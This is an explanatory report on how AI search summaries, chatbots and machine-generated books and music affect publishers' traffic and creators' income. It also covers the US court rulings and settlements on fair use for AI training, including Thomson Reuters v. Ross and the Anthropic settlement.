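| 70% | 266,000 | 278,600 |
| 100% | 380,000 | 398,000 |

A health site whose visitors mostly arrive with a question could be near the bottom of the table, below a newspaper whose readers type its name into Google.

### Why the Wikipedia estimate fell from 15% to 5%

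Google gave AI Overviews to all American users on 15 May 2024, months before they reached most other countries. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used this gap to compare search traffic to English Wikipedia articles with search traffic to their German and French versions. By the end of 2024, visits from search engines to the English articles had fallen by 5.45% relative to the German versions and by 4.82% relative to the French. That is about 100 million fewer visits a month, even though Wikipedia is one of the sources cited most in Overviews.

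The February 2026 version of the study estimated the loss at about 15%, a figure people still cite. That version counted all page views, not only those from search, and compared English with Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. It also compared numbers of views instead of percentages, which matters a lot when one language has far more readers than the others.

In the February data, average daily views per article fell by 242 in English, from 1,458 to 1,216, and by about 21 in the other four languages, from 153.4 to 132.7. Subtracting 21 from 242 leaves 221 views, which is 15% of 1,458. But the fall in the other languages was 13.5%. If English views had also fallen by 13.5% without Overviews, they would have reached 1,261. Overviews would then account for only the remaining 45 views, or about 3.5%.

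The current version avoids this problem by comparing percentage changes, but the result still depends on the comparison language. Relative to Japanese, over a shorter period, English search visits fell by 16.5%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan give that result less weight because the Japanese edition's audience differs more from the English edition's.

A loss of 5% is compatible with the much larger effect in the experiment, because many readers of English Wikipedia live outside the United States and only some searches triggered an Overview in 2024. If half of the search visits came from Americans, and a quarter of those came from searches with an Overview, a 40% cut in the affected visits would reduce total search visits by 5%.

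### What the traffic figures show

The Pew Research Center studied more than 68,000 Google searches by 900 Americans in 2025. *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that people clicked a source cited in an AI Overview only 1% of the time. They clicked ordinary results about half as often when an Overview appeared.

Google called Pew's methodology flawed and its set of queries skewed. Comparing searches with and without Overviews can mislead, because Google may show Overviews mainly for simple questions that would lead to few clicks anyway. But the experiment suggests that this bias is small. When the extension hid the Overviews, searches that would have shown one led to 0.61 clicks each, compared with 0.66 for other searches.

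Before-and-after comparisons are less reliable. The marketing agency Seer Interactive looked at searches with Overviews at 42 client organisations between June 2024 and September 2025, and found that click rates fell by 61% for organic results and 68% for advertisements. Overviews had no measurable effect on advertising clicks in the experiment, so something else was probably lowering both rates. DMG Media, which owns the *Daily Mail*, told the British competition authority that its click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89% (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*), but that figure describes its worst cases, so its average loss was smaller.

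The broadest figures come from Chartbeat, whose software counts visits to thousands of websites. Its *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) gives most of the numbers in the table, and Abu-Fadel reports the latest figure for Google referrals.

| Chartbeat's figures | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Search visits, sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day | two years to early 2026 | −60% |
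| Search visits, sites with 10,000 to 100,000 | two years to early 2026 | −47% |
| Search visits, sites with more than 100,000 | two years to early 2026 | −22% |
| Page views from Google Search | December 2024 to December 2025 | −34% |
| Google Search referrals, hundreds of publishers | July 2025 to July 2026 | −40% |
| Page views from all sources | 2024 to 2025 | −6% |

Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) presents the figures by publisher size as changes over two years. Chartbeat's own report labels the same figures as changes over one year, so the speed of the decline is uncertain. In both reports, small publishers had the largest declines, whereas Google News brought its largest gains to smaller outlets. Small sites depend more on search because they have fewer readers who come to them directly.

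Overviews alone can hardly explain a 40% fall in a single year. By July 2025 they had already been running in the United States for more than a year, and an effect of 39.8% per search would produce roughly such a fall only if they spread from none of a site's searches to all of them over the following year. AI Mode, changes to Google's ranking and people moving to chatbots may all have contributed. Overviews may also have become better at answering questions since the experiment.

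The decline has been faster than publishers expected. Media managers surveyed for the Reuters Institute's 2026 forecast expected search referrals to fall by 43% over three years (University of Oxford, *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*). In November 2026, the publisher Ziff Davis said its organic Google referrals had fallen by about 37% (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*).

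### Chatbots send few readers

Chatbots also reduce the number of searches. In *ChatGPT Access Tied To 9% Drop In Traditional Search*, Southern (2026) describes a research paper that links a 9% fall in traditional searching to wider access to ChatGPT's search feature. A reader who asks ChatGPT instead of Google sees no list of links unless the chatbot provides one.

ChatGPT's referrals to sites in Chartbeat's network more than tripled during 2025, but all chatbots together still supplied less than 1% of page views. In North America, search fell from 21% of publishers' page views in the third quarter of 2025 to 12% a year later, according to Rijo (2026), *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds*. Chatbot referrals would have to grow many times over to make up for that drop of nine percentage points. Chatbots' true share may be somewhat higher than measured,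 because some visits from apps arrive with no record of their source.

The few visits that chatbots send are unevenly spread. About 95% of clicks out of ChatGPT go to a handful of sites, according to Similarweb data in Jarboe (2026), *AI Search Isn't Replacing Google, It's Layering On Top*. Within Chartbeat's network, news sites received the most page views from chatbots, but only 4.8 per article, compared with 10.6 for home and garden sites, possibly because gardening guides stay useful for longer than news reports.

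### Google's reply

Google disputes that it is harming publishers. Liz Reid, its head of search, has described the clicks that follow an Overview as "higher-quality clicks", made by people who are more likely to stay or buy something. If so, Overviews might mostly eliminate visits of little use to publishers, such as those from readers who check a date and leave.

In their June revision, Agarwal and Sen measured how often people returned to the search results, how often they left a site within ten seconds without doing anything, and how long they stayed. None of these differed meaningfully between people who saw Overviews and people who did not. The visits that Overviews prevented therefore seem to have been about as valuable to publishers as those that remained.

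Nick Fox, another Google executive, said in May 2025 that "from our point of view the web is thriving". Publishers' figures at the time gave this claim some support. Search (including Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles) supplied 19% of referrals to 565 British and American news sites in July 2025, up from 15.5% in January 2019, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat*. But search's share could hold steady even if total referrals fell, and it has since dropped sharply in North America.

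Total page views have held up much better than search visits. Chartbeat calls this "redistribution" and attributes the 6% fall in page views in 2025 partly to a quieter year for elections. *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reports growth in direct visits, clicks within sites and visits from untracked sources such as email and messaging apps.

Some of this growth is smaller than it looks. Clicks from one page to another on the same site rose from about 38% of page views at news sites in 2024 to 41% in late 2025, but total page views were falling. If those shares applied to Chartbeat's whole network, the number of such clicks would have grown by less than 2%. Extra clicks by existing readers also do not replace a new reader who might have subscribed. Google is right that publishers' traffic has not collapsed, but its claim that the lost clicks were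 poor ones does not fit the best evidence.

### Why refusing is costly

A publisher can ask AI crawlers to stay away by listing them in its website's robots.txt file, but compliance is voluntary. Zhao and Berman (2026), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, followed 30 large newspaper sites and found that about 75% had blocked AI crawlers, starting in mid-2023. They compared visits to each site after it blocked crawlers with visits to sites that had not yet blocked them or never did.

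Visits fell by about 7% within six weeks of news sites blocking AI crawlers. A panel that recorded only human browsing showed a similar fall, though the estimate was less precise, so the drop was not just due to fewer robot visits. Zhao and Berman also repeated the comparison 50 times with random blocking dates, and none produced as large a fall. The effect was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks, and smaller news sites showed no clear effect.

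Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned the blocked newspapers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. This seems unlikely to explain a 7% drop in visits so quickly, because blocking does not undo earlier training and chatbots were sending publishers very few readers in 2023. The sample had only 30 sites, so the true drop could be anywhere from less than 1% to about 13%. The safer conclusion is that blocking brought these newspapers no extra readers and may have lost them some.

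The study's traffic comparison ends before Google launched Overviews, which leave publishers in a weaker position. A publisher that blocks Google's main crawler also disappears from ordinary search results, so British regulators have pressed for a separate opt-out. Even an opt-out covering only Overviews might not bring visits back, because Google could write the same answer from another site's page. The site in the example would then still lose most of its 159,600 visits, along with the few clicks it might have received from a link in the Overview.

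Refusal would work better if many publishers refused together, but an individual publisher has little reason to go first, as Axel Springer's experience with Google showed. Publishers with exclusive information have more power. Ezra Eeman of WAN-IFRA, a global association of news publishers, suggests that they protect their premium journalism and leave freely available material open to AI systems. He also sees an advantage for small outlets that cover local subjects few others cover. But once a local paper publishes a scoop, other sites may repeat the facts, and an Overview can then draw on those sites instead.

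Zhao and Berman also found that, compared with retail websites, newspapers increased the interactive elements on their pages by 68% and the advertising and targeting technology by 50%, but did not publish more text. Pictures and interactive graphics are harder for a chatbot to reproduce in a written answer.

Hiring of editorial staff did not drop after ChatGPT's release, and editorial jobs made up a growing share of newspapers' job advertisements. This does not prove newsrooms grew, because job advertisements do not count the people who left. The main period Zhao and Berman studied ended in May 2024, before publishers lost most of their search visits, so it is too early to tell from this study whether those losses have reduced reporting.

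## Machine-made books and music, and the supply of new human work, 2022 to 2026

The number of new books and music tracks has risen sharply since ChatGPT's release, because almost anyone can now make them with AI. It is less clear whether readers and listeners gain much from the extra works, or whether people who work without AI are producing less.

### Three times as many books

Amazon listed about 100,000 new English-language e-books a month between 2020 and mid-2022, and more than 300,000 a month by late 2025. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) reports the results of running AI-detection software on 1,000-word previews of 48,193 randomly chosen books. The software found almost no AI text in books released before 2023. The share of new books with AI text rose to 30% in 2023, 45% in 2024 and over 60% during 2025. These shares are close to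 those expected if AI accounted for all the growth in new releases since 2022, which suggests that the software was roughly right. Monthly releases of travel books grew ninefold between their 2022 and 2025 peaks, while those of literature and fiction grew by only about a third.

Reimers and Waldfogel had no sales figures for most of these books, so they measured quality by the number of Amazon ratings each one had, adjusted for its age, though this is really a measure of popularity. AI books received 61% fewer ratings than other books released in the same category and month, and had a lower average star rating.

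Most of the gap comes from who uses AI. Newcomers and authors whose earlier books had sold poorly were more likely to adopt it. When the economists compared books by the same author in 2023, the AI books got about 35% fewer ratings, and that difference has since shrunk.

The 200 most popular new books in each category each month were no more popular than before, but lower-ranked new books were more popular. This partly resembles what happened in music after Napster, when cheaper recording led to more good albums. With AI, though, the extra books have improved the middle of the market but not the top.

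Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books raised readers' consumer surplus from new releases by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. The 2025 figure ranges from 3.2% to 9.8%, depending on how readily readers swap one book for another. Earlier estimates were higher. In January 2026 Reimers and Waldfogel put the possible long-run gain at 25% to 50%, while NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) gives roughly 10% at the peak rate of releases. A retitled version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel 2026), describes the gain only as modest.

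The calculation could not have shown a loss, because it compares the full list of new books with the same list without the AI books, and in this kind of model an extra book never makes a reader worse off. It leaves out the time people waste on bad books and any human books that AI discouraged people from writing.

### More books, less money for each

So far, AI does not seem to have discouraged many established authors. Those who published before 2023 have released more books since 2024, and their output of books without AI has been stable. In the stock-image market, by contrast, Goldberg and Lam found that AI crowded out other work. One possible reason for the difference is that readers look for authors by name, while buyers of stock images rarely care who made them.

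But authors can keep writing while their books earn less. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 14,419 genre novels, nearly all self-published, released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They checked the full text of each for AI-generated text and obtained daily sales data from a large publisher. The table covers sales up to 90 days after release, including pre-orders.

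| Detected AI text | Share of books | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% of the book | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues left out titles that hardly sold, which is partly why AI text is less common in their sample than in Reimers and Waldfogel's. Books with more than 25% AI text accounted for about 20% of sales by the second quarter of 2026, up from almost none in early 2023. Eight of these books, sold under one author name, brought in $1.7 million before Amazon's cut.

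The number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew ninefold, so revenue per title fell by more than half. This comparison, the study's most striking, is misleading because the sample includes no books from before 2023. Every title was new in the sample's first quarter, but by 2026 many had been out for years. Most books sell best soon after release, so revenue per title would probably have fallen even without AI.

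The figures for each book's first 90 days are a fairer test. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, revenue per book fell in six of the eight genres, and in seven for books with no AI text. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror, where it rose by 35% and AI had spread latest and least. This is consistent with AI books taking money from human authors, a claim that now matters in copyright cases. However, one genre is weak evidence, and readers' tastes may have changed. Established authors were also releasing more books, which could lower revenue per book even if nobody bought an AI title.

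Revenue per book also differs from an author's income. If revenue per book falls by 20%, a novelist who goes from writing two books a year to three earns 20% more in total, while one who still writes two earns 20% less.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also looked for phrases that appear in at most five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a very large sample of the web. These phrases covered 45.0% of the text in the 50 top-earning AI books, 37.7% in the 50 top-earning books without AI, and 19.1% in prize-winning or shortlisted literary fiction. The overlap suggests that the successful AI books rely heavily on existing writers' language, though it does not show that they copied any particular novel.

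### Half the uploads, few of the plays

Deezer, a French streaming service, began tagging fully AI-generated tracks in 2025. By July 2026 it was receiving about 90,000 of them a day. AI tracks passed half of new uploads on the busiest days of June, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*, so headlines such as Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* need a small qualification.

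AI tracks account for only 1% to 3% of plays on Deezer, and the company says that up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025. If 85% is right, real listeners' plays of AI tracks made up 0.15% to 0.45% of all plays. Deezer does not pay for fraudulent plays, and it has started deleting AI tracks that are linked to fraud or that nobody has played for six months.

Listening to AI music may be higher on other services, because Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer had excluded more than 42 million such tracks by October 2026. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), a separate Deezer announcement, reports that nearly 57% of the about 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services that month already had an AI track in their playlists. In the survey itself, 74% of streaming users thought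 they had none. But the 57% includes people with only one AI track among thousands, so it is weak evidence of how much AI music people play.

Figures for other services are harder to compare. Spotify said in September 2025 that it had removed over 75 million "spammy" tracks in a year, but did not say how many were made with AI. Euronews' *Alarming study reveals that almost 40 per cent of music released globally* (2026) covers music that "used AI" in July 2026, which could include human recordings with AI-assisted production.

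### What AI tracks take from a royalty pool

In a pro-rata pool, a track that nobody plays takes nothing from anyone. The effect of AI tracks can be worked out using the invented country from the discussion of Spotify, where a monthly pool of $8 million covers 2 billion plays and a song with a million plays earns $4,000. If AI plays come on top of the existing ones, the song's payment becomes

$8,000,000 × 1 million ÷ (2 billion + AI plays)

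| AI tracks on the service | AI share of paid plays | Left for all other recordings | Song with 1 million plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all uploads, never played | 0% | $8,000,000 | $4,000 |
| 3% of plays, no fraud removed | 3% | $7,760,000 | $3,880 |
| 3% of plays, 85% of them removed as fraud | 0.46% | $7,963,000 | $3,982 |
| 20% of plays | 20% | $6,400,000 | $3,200 |

With Deezer's highest figures, catching the fraud cuts the song's loss from $120 to about $18. If listeners play AI tracks instead of human ones, a given AI share causes the same total loss, but the loss falls on the songs they stop playing.

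Uploads still matter indirectly because they can make streaming fraud harder to detect. A fraudster with thousands of tracks can spread fake plays so thinly that no single track looks suspicious. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a North Carolina musician with using automated accounts to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs billions of times, and said he had collected more than $10 million.

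The most quoted forecast of musicians' losses comes from a study by the consultancy PMP Strategy for CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other creators. PMP warned that about a quarter of music creators' income, or up to €4 billion, could be at risk by 2028 (久遠, 2026, *AI生成音楽が新規アップロードの50%超え、Deezerが摘発強化 EDM界では告発文化も拡大*). The forecast depends mainly on AI music's market share. PMP expected AI music to take around 20% of streaming services' revenue by 2028 and around 60% of revenue at music libraries, which license background tracks for videos and advertisements.

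The streaming assumption looks far too high on current evidence. Real listening to AI tracks on Deezer would have to grow at least 40-fold to reach 20%, unless the fraud estimate is badly wrong. The library assumption is more plausible. Like buyers of stock images, libraries' customers mostly need something suitable and care little who made it. CISAC's members have an interest in a high estimate because they are asking governments to make AI companies pay.

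### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

Programmers answer one another's questions for free on Stack Overflow, and language models have learned from those answers. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared the site with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% relative to the other sites. Experienced and inexperienced users cut back by similar amounts, and the average quality of posts, measured by users' votes, did not clearly change. This suggests that ChatGPT replaced more than the easy or repetitive questions, because losing only those should have raised the average quality of the remaining posts.

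Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, used a weighted mix of other popular websites to estimate how many visitors Stack Overflow would have had without ChatGPT. By late March 2023, the site was getting about a million fewer visitors a day, or 12%. Programming communities on Reddit had no similar decline, perhaps because people also go there to socialize.

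Wikipedia shows a weaker version of the same pattern. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu et al., 2025) compared articles whose content ChatGPT could closely reproduce with articles whose content it could not. Among popular, newly created articles, those that ChatGPT could reproduce lost more views and edits.

People who answer questions on Stack Overflow lose no income when a programmer asks ChatGPT instead. But the exchange leaves no public answer for people who later have the same problem, or for companies training new models. All three studies measure the effects of early chatbots, and today's models can answer many more programming questions.

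The economist Joshua Gans has a more hopeful model, summarised by Peyronnet (2026), in which AI handles the easy tasks, human contributors can concentrate on the hard ones, and the overall quality of shared knowledge may rise. The unchanged votes on Stack Overflow show no sign of this by mid-2023.

### How a shrinking web could feed on itself

The same paper, Peyronnet (2026), in *When Search Eats the Web*, has a bleaker model of its own, about publishers who need visits to pay for their work. It starts with publishers of different quality, θ, from 0 to 1. An AI search engine keeps a share, e, of the value of each page by answering questions itself. A publisher that stays open to crawlers earns

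r × (1 − e) × θ

where r is the revenue that search visits bring per unit of quality. One that blocks crawlers and relies on subscriptions, say, earns ωθ − κ, where ω is the revenue per unit of quality from these other sources and κ is a fixed cost of withdrawing.

The best publishers leave first, because they can spread the fixed cost over more revenue. In Peyronnet's numerical example, r is 1, ω is 0.6 and the fixed cost, κ, is 0.3. If the engine keeps 70% of the value, the best publisher earns 0.3 whether it stays open or leaves. A publisher half as good earns 0.15 by staying open and nothing by leaving.

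Visits to open publishers pay for new pages, and old pages gradually go out of date. The amount of useful material that crawlers can read settles at

K × (1 − λ ÷ n)

where K is the most the web could hold, λ is the rate at which material loses its value and n is the rate at which revenue from visits can renew it. As answers keep more of the value, n falls. Peyronnet also assumes that λ rises, because publishers switch to live data and other material that an answer cannot replace for long. The table applies the formula to his example.

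| Share of value that answers keep | Publishers who withdraw | Material left, as a share of the maximum | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 92% | 0.50 |
| 40% | 0% | 75% | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0% | 54% | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0% | 33% | 0.50 |
| 72% | 6% | 17% | 0.47 |
| 74% | 12% | 0%, eventually | – |

Beyond about 73.8%, old material loses its value faster than new pages replace it, and the supply shrinks to nothing, leaving AI answers with no new material to draw on. Peyronnet chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so they don't measure how close the real web is to a collapse.

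The collapse depends heavily on the assumption that only search visits pay for new work. Newspapers also have subscribers and direct readers, and volunteers write Wikipedia. In the example, other funding would prevent extinction if it kept renewal above a quarter of its original rate, even if answers kept all the value. The model also counts material as lost once crawlers cannot reach it. A newspaper that moves behind a paywall might keep all its reporters and continue its journalism, though AI search and people who can't afford a subscription would lose access to it.

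AI companies' need for new material gives the supply of human work some protection. In the example, a single company that considered its long-run results would keep about 54% of the value, leaving the supply at 63% of its maximum. With two such companies the figures are 62% and 52%, and with five, 69% and 36%. Each company gets the full benefit of its own extra answers but bears only part of the damage, much as in Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's account. The outcome is worse if companies ignore the future. With seven or more such companies, each would do best to keep all the value, and the supply would disappear.

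Paying publishers could also prevent the collapse if the money funds new work. Peyronnet suggests licence fees that rise with the amount a publisher produces, since a fee for its archive might not lead to any new articles. He also proposes that engines guarantee their sources a minimum number of visits, or give only part of an answer and link to the details. With payments alone, each company would still have a reason to take more than its rivals, so any limit would probably have to apply to all of them.

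## Court rulings and settlements, 2023 to 2026

Whether AI companies owe American creators anything for training on their work depends mainly on fair use, the rule that allows some uses of copyrighted material without permission or payment. Copyright owners have filed dozens of lawsuits over the question. The judges who have ruled so far disagree most about which of an author's losses count as harm.

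### Fair use and the Google Books precedent

US judges weigh four factors when deciding whether a use is fair: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for it. There is no formula for combining them, but the first and last usually matter most. For the first, judges ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it has a different purpose from the original or adds something new. Napster's users failed this test because they copied songs to listen to them, which is the same reason people bought CDs. In 2023 the Supreme Court made the test harder to pass. Andy Warhol's foundation had licensed to a magazine his portrait of the musician Prince, which was based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. The court found that this use served much the same purpose as the photograph, even though the portrait looked different.

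On the fourth fair use factor, judges consider what would happen if the same kind of copying became widespread. This helps authors suing AI companies, because copying everyone's novels could do serious harm even if copying any one of them does almost none.

AI companies relied most on the Google Books case. Google had scanned more than 20 million library books without asking the authors, so that people could search the text and see "snippets" of about an eighth of a page. It permanently hid parts of each book. Researchers working for the Authors Guild ran searches for weeks and could not recover more than 16% of any book. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that this was fair use. It reasoned that Google had copied whole books but for a new purpose, and that scattered snippets could not replace a book. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

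The appeals court accepted that Google Books might cost authors some sales. Judge Pierre Leval gave the example of a student who needs to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio. A snippet gives the year, so the student no longer needs the biography. Copyright protects the biographer's words but not the date, so this lost sale does not count as harm. By the same reasoning, a newspaper might lose many visits to AI Overviews without having a copyright claim for most of them.

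### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The first US appeals court to rule on AI training considered a search engine for lawyers rather than a chatbot. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write "headnotes", short summaries of the points of law in court opinions. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted software that could answer a lawyer's question with a passage from an opinion. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross, each with a question and four to six passages labelled by how well they answered it. The memo writers took many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes. Ross showed its users passages from opinions, which are in the public domain, but never the headnotes.

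In February 2025 a Delaware trial court held that Ross's use of 2,243 headnotes was infringement and not fair use. The law firm Jenner & Block explains that the purpose and market factors favoured Thomson Reuters, and the two less important factors favoured Ross. The court found that Ross threatened both Westlaw's market and a potential market for AI training data. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), the law professor Matthew Sag finds that the court gave little explanation of why the Google Books reasoning did not protect Ross, which had also hidden the copied text from users.

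The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves wrote that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case" (Montgomery-Reeves (2026), *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*). She cited direct evidence of competition: Ross ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, its executives hoped it would replace Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

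This shows that Ross competed with Westlaw, but not how much of the competition came from copying. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*, Thomson Reuters itself argued that Ross could have built its product from the court opinions it already had. If so, Ross didn't need to copy the headnotes, but Westlaw might have lost the same customers even without the copying.

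Creators' groups disagree about the decision. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, Madigan (2026) says the ruling should worry generative AI defendants, in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. The Authors Alliance, which favours wider access to knowledge, calls the ruling a disservice to fair use in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). Generative AI companies can point out that Ross's software created no new text and that few of them compete as directly with a single source as Ross did.

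On 2 December 2026, the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case, and Ross plans to ask the Supreme Court to take it, according to *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026). The Supreme Court accepts only a small fraction of such requests.

### Bartz, Kadrey and market dilution

In June 2025, two judges in San Francisco ruled within two days of each other that training a language model on books was highly transformative and, in the cases before them, fair use. But they disagreed about competition from the models' output.

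In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued the company that makes the chatbot Claude. They argued that Claude would produce a flood of books competing with theirs, but did not claim that it had given users copies of their work. Judge William Alsup compared their argument to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write leads to more competing books. He concluded that copyright does not protect authors from that kind of competition.

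In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison between training a language model and teaching schoolchildren to write, because one person with a model can produce far more books than any child who learns to write. Under his theory of harm, called market dilution, a company copies books to train a model, people use the model to make many new books cheaply, and readers buy some of these instead of the originals. This harm can occur even if the new books don't copy a single sentence. Chhabria thought it would often be enough to defeat a fair use defence, since authors who cannot sell their books have less reason to write them. He expected typical romance and spy novels to suffer more than the work of famous authors.

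The obvious objection is that a novelist has never been able to sue a rival for learning from her books and then outselling her. Chhabria answers that the rival did not need to make an unlicensed copy of her book, whereas Meta did, and that the fourth factor covers the effects of that copying. His reading of the law is reasonable, but it stretches market harm well beyond the Google Books case, where the question was whether people would read snippets instead of the book.

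Meta nevertheless won. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains that because Meta's use was highly transformative, the thirteen authors had to win decisively on market harm. They had hardly argued dilution or offered evidence for it. In tests, Meta's Llama reproduced no more than about 50 words from any of their books. The authors also claimed to have lost licence fees, but both judges rejected that argument. The argument is circular because Meta owes a fee for training only if training is not fair use. The Delaware court, by contrast, had counted a similar loss against Ross.

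| Case | Was the copying fair use? | Evidence on market harm | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Books, 2015 | Yes | Snippets could not replace a book | Final |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, 2025 and 2026 | No | Competing advertisements, law firms that switched | Ross plans to petition the Supreme Court |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, 2025 | Training yes, pirated library no | No claim of copied output; judge rejected the dilution argument | Settled |
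| *Kadrey v. Meta*, 2025 | Training yes | Almost none on dilution | Piracy claims continue; authors want to appeal |

The Kadrey case continues because Meta downloaded books through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system whose users normally upload to one another while they download. In September 2026 the only remaining claim was that Meta had distributed pirated books this way, according to Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*. Meta says the uploading was part of a fair use. In June the plaintiffs had asked Chhabria for permission to appeal his ruling on training, citing other judges' differing decisions (Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*). PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta* (2026) reports that he was still handling the case on 28 October, when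 he took over three more authors' suits against Meta.

Evidence of dilution is easier to find than it was in June 2025. When a stock-image marketplace admitted AI images, sales of other images fell by 28%, and AI books have taken a growing share of the market for genre novels. But authors who sue need to show the effect of copying their work without permission, not the effect of AI in general. Unlicensed training caused none of the 28% fall if a generator trained only on licensed pictures would have taken the same sales, and all of it if no usable generator could exist without unlicensed pictures. No published study of these markets has separated the effect of unlicensed training from that of AI in general.

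Evidence held by AI companies is also hard to get. Authors and publishers in three other cases against Meta asked OpenAI and Anthropic for material on subjects including how well their models write literary work. A magistrate judge refused the request in September 2026 (PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge denies bid by authors and publishers suing Meta* (2026)).

### The $1.5 billion Anthropic settlement

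Judge Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training was fair use, but the company still agreed to pay $1.5 billion because of how it had obtained many of the books. It had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them, which Alsup allowed. But it had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sites and kept them in a permanent library. Alsup ruled that this was not fair use, even if Anthropic later used some of the copies for lawful training.

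US law lets a copyright owner claim damages without proving loss, normally between $750 and $30,000 for each work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Anthropic's settlement covers 482,460 books, so the company would have owed about $362 million at $750 each and about $72 billion at $150,000 each. That range gave it good reason to settle before trial. The settlement amount therefore reflects the risk of losing in court and is very weak evidence of what the books were worth to Claude or how many sales they lost.

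Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over after Alsup retired, gave the Anthropic settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. Rights holders had filed claims for about 91% of the books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). By default, the author and publisher of a trade or university press book each receive half of the payment, while self-published authors keep all of it. Claimants for educational books had to state their own split because their contracts vary more. The table assumes, for illustration, that lawyers' fees and other costs take a fifth of the money.

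| | Per book | Author's half |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion ÷ 482,460 books | $3,109 | $1,555 |
| After costs of 20% | $2,487 | $1,244 |

These amounts would rise by about a tenth if the money for unclaimed books were shared among the claimed ones. For comparison, the median American author in the Authors Guild's survey earned $2,000 from books in 2022. So the payment is worth having, although it is made only once.

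Most of the seven million pirated copies do not qualify for the settlement. Many were duplicates, and the settlement covers only books that have an ISBN or Amazon number and were registered with the US Copyright Office, generally within five years of publication and before Anthropic downloaded them. This leaves out many self-published and foreign authors, who are less likely to register. The settlement also leaves out authors whose books Anthropic bought and scanned, and everyone whose articles, songs or web pages the company used.

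Some copyright owners thought the settlement was too small. TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) reports that Martínez-Olguín rejected objections to its size and to the lawyers' fees. The journalist John Carreyrou and five other writers had already filed a separate suit against Anthropic and other AI companies, complaining that $3,000 was only 2% of the legal maximum.

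The settlement is the largest known in a US copyright case, but it creates no general right to payment for training. Under Alsup's ruling, an AI company that buys one copy of each book would owe authors nothing more. A paperback might cost it $15, compared with the roughly $3,000 per book that Anthropic is paying.

### News publishers against OpenAI, Brave and others

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023, accusing them of using millions of articles to build products that compete with the paper. In September 2026 a court unsealed internal messages from the case. *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who wrote that OpenAI's products posed an "existential threat" to publishers and "are largely substitutive, period". A Microsoft executive warned that the companies had started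 a "doom loop" that would damage both the web and their own models. Peyronnet's model of a shrinking web describes much the same process.

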